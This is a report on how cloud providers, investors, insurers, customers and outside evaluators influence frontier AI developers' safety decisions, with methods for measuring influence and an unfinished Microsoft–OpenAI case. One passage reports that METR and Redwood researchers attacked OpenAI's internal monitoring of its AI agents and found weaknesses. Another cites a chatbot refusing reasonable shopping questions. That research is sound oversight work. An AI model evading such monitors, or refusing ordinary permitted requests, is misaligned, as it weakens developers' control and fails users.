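# How cloud providers, chip suppliers, insurers, customers and investors influence safety decisions on frontier AI models

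## Who can affect a frontier developer's decisions, and through what

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available when it is released. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these companies, called "developers" below, decides within the law whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections. A developer rents computing power from cloud companies, which fill their data centres with other firms' chips. It also raises money from investors, buys insurance, sells to businesses, governments and the public, reaches phones through app stores, and lets outside specialists test some of its models. All of these parties have something the developer wants, which gives them some chance of changing what it does.

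A non-developer stakeholder is an organisation or group outside the developer that can affect the developer's decisions or has to live with them. Its lever is the resource or relationship through which it acts. This section covers safety-relevant decisions, which are choices about training, releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model, or about its safeguards, that change the risk of harm. A safeguard is a measure that limits what a released model will do or who may use it. The developer's usage policy also sets limits, through written rules on what customers may do with its models.

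Safety-relevant decisions come up at six points in a model's life:

- Training: a developer may put off a large training run until its engineers have closed a hole in the test environment.
- Internal use: its own staff may work for months with a model that nobody outside has.
- Release: it may open a model to a few hundred testers and wait before offering it to everyone.
- Choice of users: it may sell a model with strong hacking skills to vetted security firms only.
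- Safeguards: it may add a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, or loosen one that blocks too much.
- Withdrawal: it may take a model out of service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Most outsiders can influence only the later decisions about a model. While a model exists only on the developer's own machines, app stores have no leverage over it, and neither do customers who have never heard of it.

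### Insiders and outsiders

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) identifies nine groups that can influence a company's AI work. Three are inside the corporation (managers, workers and investors) and six are outside it (business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments). Suppliers, customers and insurers all count as business partners, although each can withhold different things from a developer.

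One of their running examples, the sale of facial recognition to the police, shows how the groups' efforts overlap. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against Amazon's sales of the technology to governments, and hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter demanding that it stop selling to law enforcement, but Amazon continued. In 2019 shareholders proposed a resolution asking the board to prohibit sales to government agencies, and in 2020 they proposed another asking for an independent study. Amazon tried to block the vote, but the US securities regulator prevented that. Both resolutions failed. Later in 2020, amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. Amazon did the same shortly afterwards, and then Microsoft, whose president mentioned the other two firms' steps in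 an interview.

Cihon and colleagues think the ACLU's campaign may have laid the groundwork for Amazon's change of course, but they also allow that each company might have changed course without the others. Their account doesn't establish who influenced Amazon, nor was it meant to. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), a think tank that counts the survey as part of its own research, noted in its summary that the work maps opportunities without evaluating how effective any of them is.

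This report counts investors as outsiders, whereas Cihon and colleagues count them as insiders because corporate governance theory treats shareholders as the principals for whom managers act as agents, and because shareholders can in principle replace the board. But a frontier developer's investors don't train its models or set its safeguards. Like suppliers and customers, they influence the people who do, in their case by giving or withholding money. Some of the largest investors are also separate companies with their own products to sell. Treating investors as part of the corporation would hide some of the influence this report examines.

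According to the survey, activist investors launched 205 campaigns across all industries in 2019 and won 76 board seats. At Alphabet, Google's parent, an investor proposal for a board committee on societal risk failed partly because the founders, who hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares, did not support it.

### What each outsider can withhold

Computing power is the input a developer can least easily do without. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with multi-year commitments. A cloud provider can refuse or delay capacity. Many providers also resell models to their own business customers and can drop a model from their catalogue. Providers usually want full data centres and products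 that sell without a scandal. A provider that has built data centres for one developer also depends on that developer and cannot easily stop serving it.

Chip suppliers influence developers less directly. A supplier such as Nvidia can limit how many chips a developer gets or supply a rival first, and its main aim is to sell as many chips as possible.

Investors can decline to join the next funding round, sell what they hold, complain to management, vote or sue. They mostly want growth, though a minority also ask about social risk. A developer that spends more than it earns has more reason to listen to them than a profitable one does.

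An insurer can refuse cover, charge more for it, or exclude AI from the policy. It wants losses that it can predict and price. Cihon and colleagues point out that insurers have made cybersecurity frameworks a condition of cover and could do the same for AI, but that some AI risks are too hard to quantify, or too extreme, for insurers to handle. An insurer may exclude a risk it cannot price, which protects the insurer without requiring the developer to do anything.

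Business customers can take their money elsewhere, and they have a reason to care about safety that doesn't depend on conscience. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets it out as a game in three moves:

1. The company that provides the model chooses how much to invest in its safety, *n*.
2. Each customer firm *i* bargains with the provider over an access fee, *t*ᵢ.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety work to do for itself, *k*ᵢ.

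*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose customer firms face reputational damage or fines from accidents such as unqualified advice or toxic output. The provider is assumed to lose nothing directly. The firms are willing to pay it for extra safety training because they would otherwise have to do the work themselves or bear the accidents, and this fee gives the provider a reason to do the training. The assumption is a strong one, since real developers also have reputations and face lawsuits, but it isolates the customers' influence. It also shows the limit of that influence, because nobody in the model has a reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders that never leads to a fine or scandal for the customer.

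Governments buy AI models as businesses do, but their contracts are larger and they can also legislate. A health ministry may ask for tighter safeguards, while a defence ministry may ask for fewer, as the Pentagon did when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude.

Individual users can leave or complain in public. Their departures matter to a large developer only when many leave, and users find it hard to move together. According to Cihon and colleagues, users stay because of the effort of learning a new product, the trouble of moving their data, and the added value of services that other people also use. Users generally want a product that is useful and pleasant, and some get attached to a particular model, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o.

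Apple and Google can remove a developer's app from the app stores used on most of the world's phones. They want apps that follow their content rules, bring in revenue and don't cause trouble with regulators. They can act quickly, but the effect is limited because the same model usually stays available on the web.

Rivals also put pressure on a developer by releasing competing models, and prospective employees do so by taking jobs elsewhere. Their influence is mainly indirect, because a developer that fears losing customers or staff to a competitor will weigh every other demand differently.

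One firm can hold several of these roles at once. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, rents it computing power, sells its models and builds models of its own. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells Claude to its cloud customers. A firm that both invests in a developer and resells its models may want a new model released quickly but worry about customer complaints if it misbehaves. When the developer gives way to such a firm, outsiders can seldom tell which role influenced the decision.

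### Influence in either direction

In this report, an actor influences a decision when its conduct makes the decision different from what it would otherwise have been, whether or not the actor intended this. The effect can be good or bad. A bank that will not buy a model without proof of testing pushes the developer towards caution. A customer who threatens to leave because the model refuses too many requests is also using the threat of lost business, but pushes the developer away from caution, as does an investor who wants the next release out before a rival's.

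In the September 2026 argument over the pace of AI development, powerful outsiders took the less cautious side. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down the improvement of their models, and rival developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A chip supplier has an obvious interest in its customers not slowing down, though not every such position should be attributed to financial interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same complaint about investors, who they think could price in risk but more often reward speed.

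### Inspecting, publishing and stopping

Outside evaluators supply knowledge of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this for several developers. In October 2026, METR described how one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator can refuse to do the work or to lend a developer its reputation. It usually wants more access, more time and the freedom to publish.

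Outside evaluators have little influence because developers control their access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or pays for them, and that the developer sets the terms in both cases. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, although they do give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Researchers who probe a model can lose access to it or face legal threats, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts among the obstacles to outside scrutiny.

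Inspecting a model, publishing the findings and stopping a decision are three separate powers, as METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Three METR researchers then reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions, but the possibility of a veto can still influence what reviewers write.

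The terms improved in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish, and Anthropic still picks the evaluators (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

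The value of the right to publish became clearer on 5 November. Under a separate agreement, METR had spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disagree publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

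Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but outsiders can't really tell because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need.

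Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with nothing to connect them. They write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", and that, as far as they can see, no developer has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. They compare this with bank supervision, which Amodei had offered as a model for his embedded evaluators. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay. It can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

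The claim looks right about evaluators' formal powers in October 2026. It is a weaker guide to their influence, because a published warning may lead a board, a regulator or a large customer to act. New laws may also strengthen the first of the three powers. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. Inspection is now voluntary, and this requirement would make at least some of it compulsory. California's law sets up a way to certify evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one.

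The outsiders with the most power to delay a developer are mostly not the ones who examine its work. A cloud provider could cut off computing capacity without having read any evaluations, while METR can read a great deal but has no such power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that evaluators paid from a pooled fund become supervisors with a contractual right to halt a short list of actions, such as a training run above a set size. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make this supervision a condition of providing money, insurance or compute. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the proposal's main weakness, which is that a contract binds only those who sign it. A developer that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw, restructure,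 or move the work to a jurisdiction the contract does not reach.

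## How influence is identified and measured

A list of the ways outsiders can put pressure on a developer shows who could change a decision, but not who did. A cloud provider that could cut off a developer's computing power may never threaten to do so, and a developer may give way to a customer before the customer complains. Management scholars have mostly studied which outsiders managers listen to and how those outsiders press their demands. Political scientists have tried to measure the effects of such pressure, usually in studies of lobbyists and governments.

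### Whom managers listen to

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers give a group attention according to its power, its legitimacy and the urgency of its claim. They called the resulting priority "salience". *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) draws on this idea to analyse AI supply chains and defines each attribute. Power is the capacity to achieve intended outcomes in dealings with others, whether through money, force, expertise or argument. Legitimacy is a general perception that an actor's conduct is proper by the norms of its society. Urgency covers how soon a claim needs an answer and how important it is.

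A group can have some of these attributes without the others. A small hospital that finds a model giving dangerous advice has a legitimate and urgent claim on the developer but almost no power over it. A large cloud provider has power over the same developer whether or not anyone thinks it should have a say in its safety filters.

Salience explains which stakeholders get managers' attention, but attention is only a step towards influence. A board may spend a whole meeting on a customer's complaint and then release the AI model as planned. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years*, a 2021 review by Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, who include the salience model's three originators, still describes explaining how managers identify and rank stakeholders as a continuing challenge.

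Hopkins and colleagues sort the participants in AI supply chains into six roles: infrastructure providers (chips, data centres and cloud services), data providers, model providers, intermediaries, firms that offer AI to users, and the users themselves. They focus on power and urgency and omit legitimacy, because these supply chains are too new to have settled norms about who may claim what. They also leave regulators outside the chain, which is harder to do in a study of release decisions because a firm that fears a regulator may pass the pressure on to the developer.

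One paper uses an invented case to examine what happens after a harm. A company updates a model that transcribes doctors' speech, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms spoken in certain accents. A second company's model uses these transcripts to estimate the risk of sepsis, and it starts to miss dangerous cases. Several hospitals then cancel their contracts with the sepsis company, although the fault lies with the transcription company, which may never find out.

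Customers can put real pressure on the wrong firm. Changing supplier may not help, since the replacement sepsis model may depend on the same transcription. If one firm sells all the parts as a bundle, a hospital can't reject only the faulty one. A customer's power to leave therefore depends on how the market is structured and how much it would cost to switch.

Hopkins and colleagues also describe a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because of the underlying model's safety mechanisms. The shop's request for looser safeguards may be as legitimate and urgent as the hospital's complaint, so an outsider's salience does not indicate whether its influence makes a model safer.

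### Withholding, setting conditions and finding an ally

Jeff Frooman argued in 1999 that researchers had looked at who a company's stakeholders are and what they want, but had neglected how they try to get it. His answer starts from dependence. As *Stakeholder Influence*, a summary on a website for project managers, explains, an outsider can withhold a resource, as strikers withhold labour, or keep supplying it on conditions. The outsider can do either directly or through an ally on whom the company depends. Frooman's model predicts the choice from who needs whom:

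| | The outsider can do without the company | The outsider needs the company |
|---|---|---|
| **The company needs the outsider** | The outsider withholds the resource | The outsider sets conditions on the resource |
| **The company can do without the outsider** | An ally withholds a resource | An ally sets conditions on a resource |

The reasoning is that an outsider's threat to walk away works only if the outsider can manage without the developer. This implies that a cloud provider with other customers waiting may refuse a developer capacity, while one that depends on the developer will ask for changes but keep providing capacity. If an evaluator needs access to a developer's models but the developer doesn't need the evaluator, the evaluator would do better to persuade a large customer to demand testing.

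Frooman's own example was canned tuna. Fishing fleets were catching tuna in purse seine nets, which also killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year. In January 1988 the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called on consumers to boycott StarKist and circulated a video of dolphins dying in the nets. By 1990 about 60 percent of the public knew of the issue, and that year StarKist and two other large canners agreed to stop buying tuna caught this way. The group sold nothing to StarKist and bought little from it, so it put pressure on the company through shoppers who stopped buying its tuna, and StarKist then set a condition for its own suppliers.

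Influence can also pass through a chain of several parties. *Building Chains and Directing Flows* (Zietsma and Winn, 2008) follows a 24-year conflict over the clearcutting of rainforest in British Columbia. Environmentalists blockaded the logging roads of MacMillan Bloedel, the province's largest forest company. The company got court injunctions, but television news brought the blockades to the public's attention. Zietsma and Winn describe how campaigners in such a conflict can build a chain in which the public presses the sellers of consumer products, and the sellers press their suppliers. The company can also try to reverse the chain by persuading the intermediaries to press the campaigners. In 1998 MacMillan Bloedel announced that it would phase out clearcutting.

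Chains like these make it harder to tell who influenced a developer. If a newspaper alarms a bank, the bank asks its cloud provider for assurances, and the provider asks the developer for a stricter filter, the developer's records may show only the cloud provider. A researcher can use Frooman's table to work out where to look, and can check its prediction against what an outsider did. But the table describes how outsiders are likely to act, and an outsider who chooses the right strategy may still fail to influence the developer.

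### Comparing the outcome with what each actor wanted

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three ways of finding out whether an interest group had influence: preference attainment, attributed influence and process tracing. All three face the same difficulties. A group can lobby officials directly, campaign in public, help choose who decides, or rely on governments wanting its investment. Another group may be pushing the other way, and the group may have had its effect before there was a formal proposal. Each difficulty has a counterpart at an AI developer. For example, an investor may call the chief executive or help choose a director, and the decision that mattered may have been a decision not to train a model.

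Dür defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. The definition used here is broader because it also counts unintended effects.

Preference attainment is the simplest of the three to calculate. A researcher needs to know where the developer started, what the actor wanted and where the developer ended up. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how cautious a release is, with 0 for a model open to everyone without safeguards and 100 for no release at all. (All the figures in the worked examples here are illustrative and describe no real case.) The developer starts at 20, the actor wants 100, and the outcome is 70. The score is the developer's shift divided by the shift that the actor wanted:

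(70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 50 / 80 = 0.625

The developer moved five-eighths of the way towards the actor's wish. Dür recounts that Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used a similar measure on 15 European Commission proposals. They took the distance between a group's ideal position and the lead ministry's first position, and subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final national position. With the figures above, this gives 80 − 30 = 50 points, and dividing by the original 80 gives 0.625 again.

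A second actor who also wanted 100 would score 0.625 too, even if it had never contacted the developer and nobody there had heard of it. The two scores would add up to 1.25, more than the whole distance. This kind of score measures how satisfied an actor should be with the outcome. Treating it as influence requires another reason to think the actor caused the shift.

The starting point can also distort the score. Suppose the developer expected the actor's objection and so opened at 60 instead of 20. The outcome is still 70, but the score falls to (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25 because it leaves out the 40 points the developer had already moved in anticipation of the objection.

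Actors also overstate what they want to gain bargaining power. If the actor asked for 100 but would have been content with 70, it got everything it wanted, and its true score is 1. Dür considers the difficulty of establishing real preferences a critical problem for this method, because interviews are likely to bring out strategic positions.

An actor that loses may still have influenced the decision. For example, a developer might tighten its restrictions from 20 to 70, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter, when it would have gone to 90 without pressure from a business customer that wanted no restrictions. The customer lowered the result by 20 points, but its score is negative because the developer still moved away from what it wanted. Dür calls such opposing pressure counteractive lobbying, and it is one reason why a researcher can't infer influence from which side won.

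One variant compares actors in pairs to see whose preference was closer to the final decision. Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts tried it on the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention and found that the United States had substantially less influence than the European Union or Japan. Dür suspects that this result reflects a flaw in the method, which penalises actors with extreme preferences. A country that wanted very little action and moved the others part of the way towards its position would still appear weak.

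Despite these faults, preference attainment can detect influence that leaves no public trace. If a private telephone call worked, its effect should appear in the outcome. Researchers can also apply the method to many decisions, so that mistakes about single cases may cancel out, though this is unlikely with only a few cases. Another weakness is that a single scale combines things outsiders may care about separately, such as who gets a model and what it refuses to do. Dür makes a similar point about groups that lose on 80 percent of issues but win on the 20 percent that matter to them.

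### Asking those who should know

Researchers measure attributed influence by asking an organisation to judge its own influence, or by asking other participants or observers who know the field to judge it. These surveys are relatively easy to run. Someone who was close to a decision will also probably take account of telephone calls, public campaigns and unspoken fears together, which no scoring rule does.

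The answers are perceptions, though, and respondents often have a stake in what they report. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that nobody organises against it. In a survey on European trade policy by Dür and Dirk De Bièvre, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained, perhaps sincerely, that they had little influence compared with the other.

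Outside experts have less to gain, but they tend to generalise from a few famous cases or repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. A similar survey about AI would probably rank the large cloud providers first, and readers would struggle to tell whether respondents knew of any decision a provider had changed. Surveys also seldom record what an actor changed, so a rating of four out of five for an investor's influence does not show whether the investor delayed a model's release or sped it up.

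### Tracing how the decision came about

Process tracing means reconstructing the steps that led to one decision and checking them against rival explanations. Dür lists what researchers look at: what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whether it had access to decision-makers, how they responded, how closely the result matched the group's wishes, and whether the group said it was satisfied. Maria Green Cowles, for example, argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that prepared the single market. She pointed to the club's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

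Tracing influence is slow work. For a thesis at the London School of Economics, Rasmussen used documents and 144 interviews to trace lobbying on four legislative files in the European Parliament. Zietsma and Winn used 69 interviews and about 5,000 newspaper articles to study a single conflict, but 52 of those interviews were with executives and managers of forest companies.

A large pile of evidence can still be worth little. Governments that already wanted a single market would also have welcomed industrialists who agreed with them, so the access that Cowles found fits more than one explanation. What counts is how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rivals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this exactly. Let D be the claim that an actor was decisive, meaning that the developer would have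 decided differently without it, and let E be a piece of evidence:

P(D|E) = P(E|D) P(D) / [P(E|D) P(D) + P(E|not D) P(not D)]

Suppose that a developer postpones a model after a call from its cloud provider. Before looking at the details, a researcher puts the probability that the provider was decisive at 0.30. Then an internal message turns up, written the day after the call, which tells staff to find out what the provider would accept. The researcher judges that such a message would exist with probability 0.8 if the provider was decisive and 0.2 if it was not:

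(0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The next find is a timetable from a week before the call, and it already shows a possible delay. The researcher judges this half as likely if the provider was decisive (0.3) as if it was not (0.6):

(0.3 × 0.63) / (0.3 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.37) ≈ 0.46

So the two documents leave the question close to even, though either might have made a headline. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same documents, a researcher who began at 0.10 would end at about 0.18, and one who began at 0.50 would end at about 0.67, although the second decimal place is meaningless. The calculations are useful mainly because they make the researcher state what each document would look like if the favoured explanation were wrong.

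The items must also be independent of each other, both when D is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Two newspaper reports of the same message from the same leak are one piece of evidence. Someone who counted it twice would raise the probability of D from 0.30 to about 0.87.

Political scientists have names for two especially useful kinds of evidence. A hoop test checks for something that almost has to be there if the explanation is true. Failing it nearly rules the explanation out, while passing it helps only a little, since other explanations can pass as well. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it almost settles the matter. Failing to find it does less damage, because true explanations often leave no such evidence behind. Here are invented figures for both, starting again from 0.30:

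| Evidence | Probability if the provider was decisive | Probability if it was not | Result if the evidence is found | Result if a full search shows it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the provider raised its objection before the developer decided | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Smoking-gun test: board minutes give the objection as the reason for the delay | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

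The researcher has to choose the hoop test, a condition an explanation must meet to remain viable, with care. An objection made after the decision can't have caused it, but the developer may have expected the objection and acted on that expectation. The hoop test for that explanation is whether the developer had any reason to expect an objection.

Process tracing has no natural unit for measuring influence, so two researchers can agree on every fact and still disagree on how influential an actor was. Dür gives the example of an oil companies' forum that fended off a European compensation fund for oil pollution and, as it wanted, got decisions moved to the international level. The case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. Under the definition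 used here, both judgments also need an estimate of what would have happened if the forum had not intervened.

Dür expects process tracing to understate influence, because evidence of some causal steps is missing, and preference attainment to overstate it, because agreement can be mistaken for causation. He recommends combining methods, though he acknowledges that this takes more work and that the results may conflict. For a single decision by an AI developer, it probably makes sense to use preference attainment first to identify which actors got something they wanted, then process tracing to check whether they contributed to the decision. Participants' judgements can serve as additional evidence. Event studies of share prices measure how a stock market reacted to an announcement, not who influenced a decision.

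### What the record leaves out

The contracts that give outsiders most of their power are usually confidential. A cloud agreement may allow the provider to suspend service over dangerous use, and neither company has a reason to publish the clause. Dür warns that researchers who find no sign of lobbying may conclude that there was none, when it actually took place in private. The weight of missing evidence depends on how likely that evidence was to become public. If a private threat would leak only one time in ten, finding no leak lowers an initial 0.30 probability that a threat was made to only about 0.28.

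When people do talk, they usually have an interest in how the story is told. Burdett Loomis and Allan Cigler, whom Dür quotes, observed that lobbying groups claim impact while decision-makers claim to be free of outside influence. Developers may be tempted either to deny outside influence or to exaggerate it. An executive who withdraws a model under pressure from a large customer may prefer to present the decision as the company's own prudence, but may be glad to blame somebody else for an unpopular restriction. If a person would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the statement shouldn't change the estimate of influence. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence, as is a document written before anyone knew the outcome.

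A decision-maker who expects opposition may give way in advance. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how the farm lobbies will react to any reform proposal. The lobbies then have little to do, and an observer who counted letters and meetings would think them weak. At an AI developer, a product team might drop a feature because it expects an app store to reject it. The best evidence would be an internal discussion of the expected reaction, though outsiders rarely see one. Differences between versions of a product can also be evidence. If a company filters certain images in its phone app but not on its website, and nothing else explains the difference, the app stores are a likely cause even if they never raised the issue with the company.

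Some decisions are overdetermined, meaning that any one of several pressures would have been enough to produce them. Suppose an insurer, a regulator and a large customer all object to the same release, and any one of them could have moved the developer from 20 to 70 on the scale above. Without the insurer, the outcome is still 70, and the same is true for each of the others. Each therefore made a difference of zero, although together they moved the developer by 50 points. It is better to credit the group, state that no single member was necessary, and then check whether any of them changed something narrower, such as the date or the wording of a filter.

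The choice of cases also introduces bias, because researchers notice decisions through visible events such as a public quarrel, a withdrawal or a lawsuit. Dür points out that case studies of lobbying tend to cover the conflicts that get the most public attention, so even a summary of many such studies won't give a reliable general picture. Lists of official proposals leave out ideas that lobbying stopped before anyone wrote them down. Eight well-known cases can show that a certain kind of influence happens and how it works, but not how often a cloud provider asks for a change or a developer refuses.

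To estimate frequencies, a researcher would need a sample that didn't depend on publicity. Dür describes a project in the United States that came close. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues. They then identified who was lobbying on each one, with what resources and in which coalitions. Money was a weak predictor of success, and business did only slightly better than other groups. Both results would have surprised many experts, which is a good reason to study AI the same way. Researchers could ask randomly chosen staff at developers, cloud providers and large customers about the last release decision they worked on, even if it was routine. The staff would need their employers' permission to answer.

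Hopkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no significant analysis of the relative power of participants in AI supply chains. They used several datasets and information from companies to sort participants into roles. Such data can show who supplies whom, but not whether a supplier's wishes changed a release. Their study fills part of the gap, but its account of how power shapes a response rests on the invented hospital case. Evidence on particular safety decisions by frontier developers comes mainly from documents, news reports and statements by those involved, so process tracing is the most useful of the three methods for the cases that follow.

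### The case record

Each of the eight cases ends with a short case record, so that readers can compare a dispute over chips with one over a chatbot's personality. It has six fields:

- **Decision:** what the developer did or put off, and when.
- **What the actor wanted:** its demand, and its real aim if there is evidence of a different one. For an unintended effect, the record says so.
- **Lever:** the resource or relationship through which the actor had its effect.
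- **Direction:** whether the effect made harm less likely, more likely, or had no clear effect on safety. A delay does not count as safer just because it is a delay.
- **Likely outcome without it:** the best estimate of what the developer would have done if the actor had behaved differently.
- **Strength of evidence:** strong, moderate or weak.

The grade rates the evidence that the actor changed the decision. It does not measure how large or welcome the change was, and the evidence for a small effect can be strong.

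Evidence is **strong** when a document or at least two independent sources link the decision to the actor in a way that would be very surprising if the actor had made no difference. The order of events must also be consistent with the actor's influence, and the main rival explanations must have been tested and failed. Two articles based on the same leak count as one source.

Evidence of an actor's influence is **moderate** when the actor had a usable way to affect the decision, the order of events fits, and at least one credible source links the actor to the decision, but another explanation remains plausible. When several causes were each sufficient to produce a decision, the evidence for any single actor's influence is usually moderate, even if the evidence for the causes' combined effect is strong.

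Evidence is **weak** when the claim rests on timing, on a match between the actor's wishes and the outcome, or on the word of someone who gains from being believed. The actor may still have had influence when the evidence is weak. Anticipatory influence will often get this grade because a developer that gives way in advance leaves little evidence.

The grades are words rather than numbers because the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, so a figure such as 0.46 would suggest false precision. The evidence that the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign changed Amazon's policy on facial recognition is graded weak. The organisation got much of what it had asked for, but the protests of 2020 and IBM's withdrawal might well have led Amazon to make the same announcement without the campaign.

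## Microsoft and OpenAI: from the release of GPT-4 to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By early 2023 Microsoft was its largest investor and its only cloud provider. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models to its own business customers and built them into products such as the search engine Bing, which competed with OpenAI's ChatGPT for users.

Much of the evidence about how Microsoft used this position comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. In it, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the laboratory's nonprofit purpose. GeekWire read more than 200 documents from the case, but cautioned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

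### What Microsoft paid and what it got

Microsoft started as an ordinary supplier to OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, negotiated $50 million of computing over three years, and OpenAI moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's executives worked out the cost and refused, so OpenAI took the project to Google.

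By 2019 Microsoft had become more interested in OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had looked into how far ahead Google was in training models and told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the gap worried him. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that summer, and the two companies have renegotiated their agreement several times since. Some of the terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

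| Date | Money | Exclusivity and control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Exclusive right to supply cloud computing, a commercial licence, and approval rights over major decisions |
| September 2020 | None reported | Exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion more | The companies keep the deal private until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion more | Azure is still OpenAI's only source of computing |
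| October 2025 | Microsoft's stake becomes about 27 percent; OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Exclusive rights until AGI, but no right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft get a cap | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI may sell through any cloud |

The 2019 approval rights covered mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. They formally belonged to a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, but Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

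These rights affected a safety promise in OpenAI's charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help that project instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, made this clause his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*. OpenAI is not publicly known to have invoked the clause, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have used the veto.

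Microsoft's money also came with commercial expectations. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response.

### The early use of GPT-4 in Bing

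In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to go to the board before its first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft described this process in a statement of its safety policies and said the companies had applied it to GPT-4.

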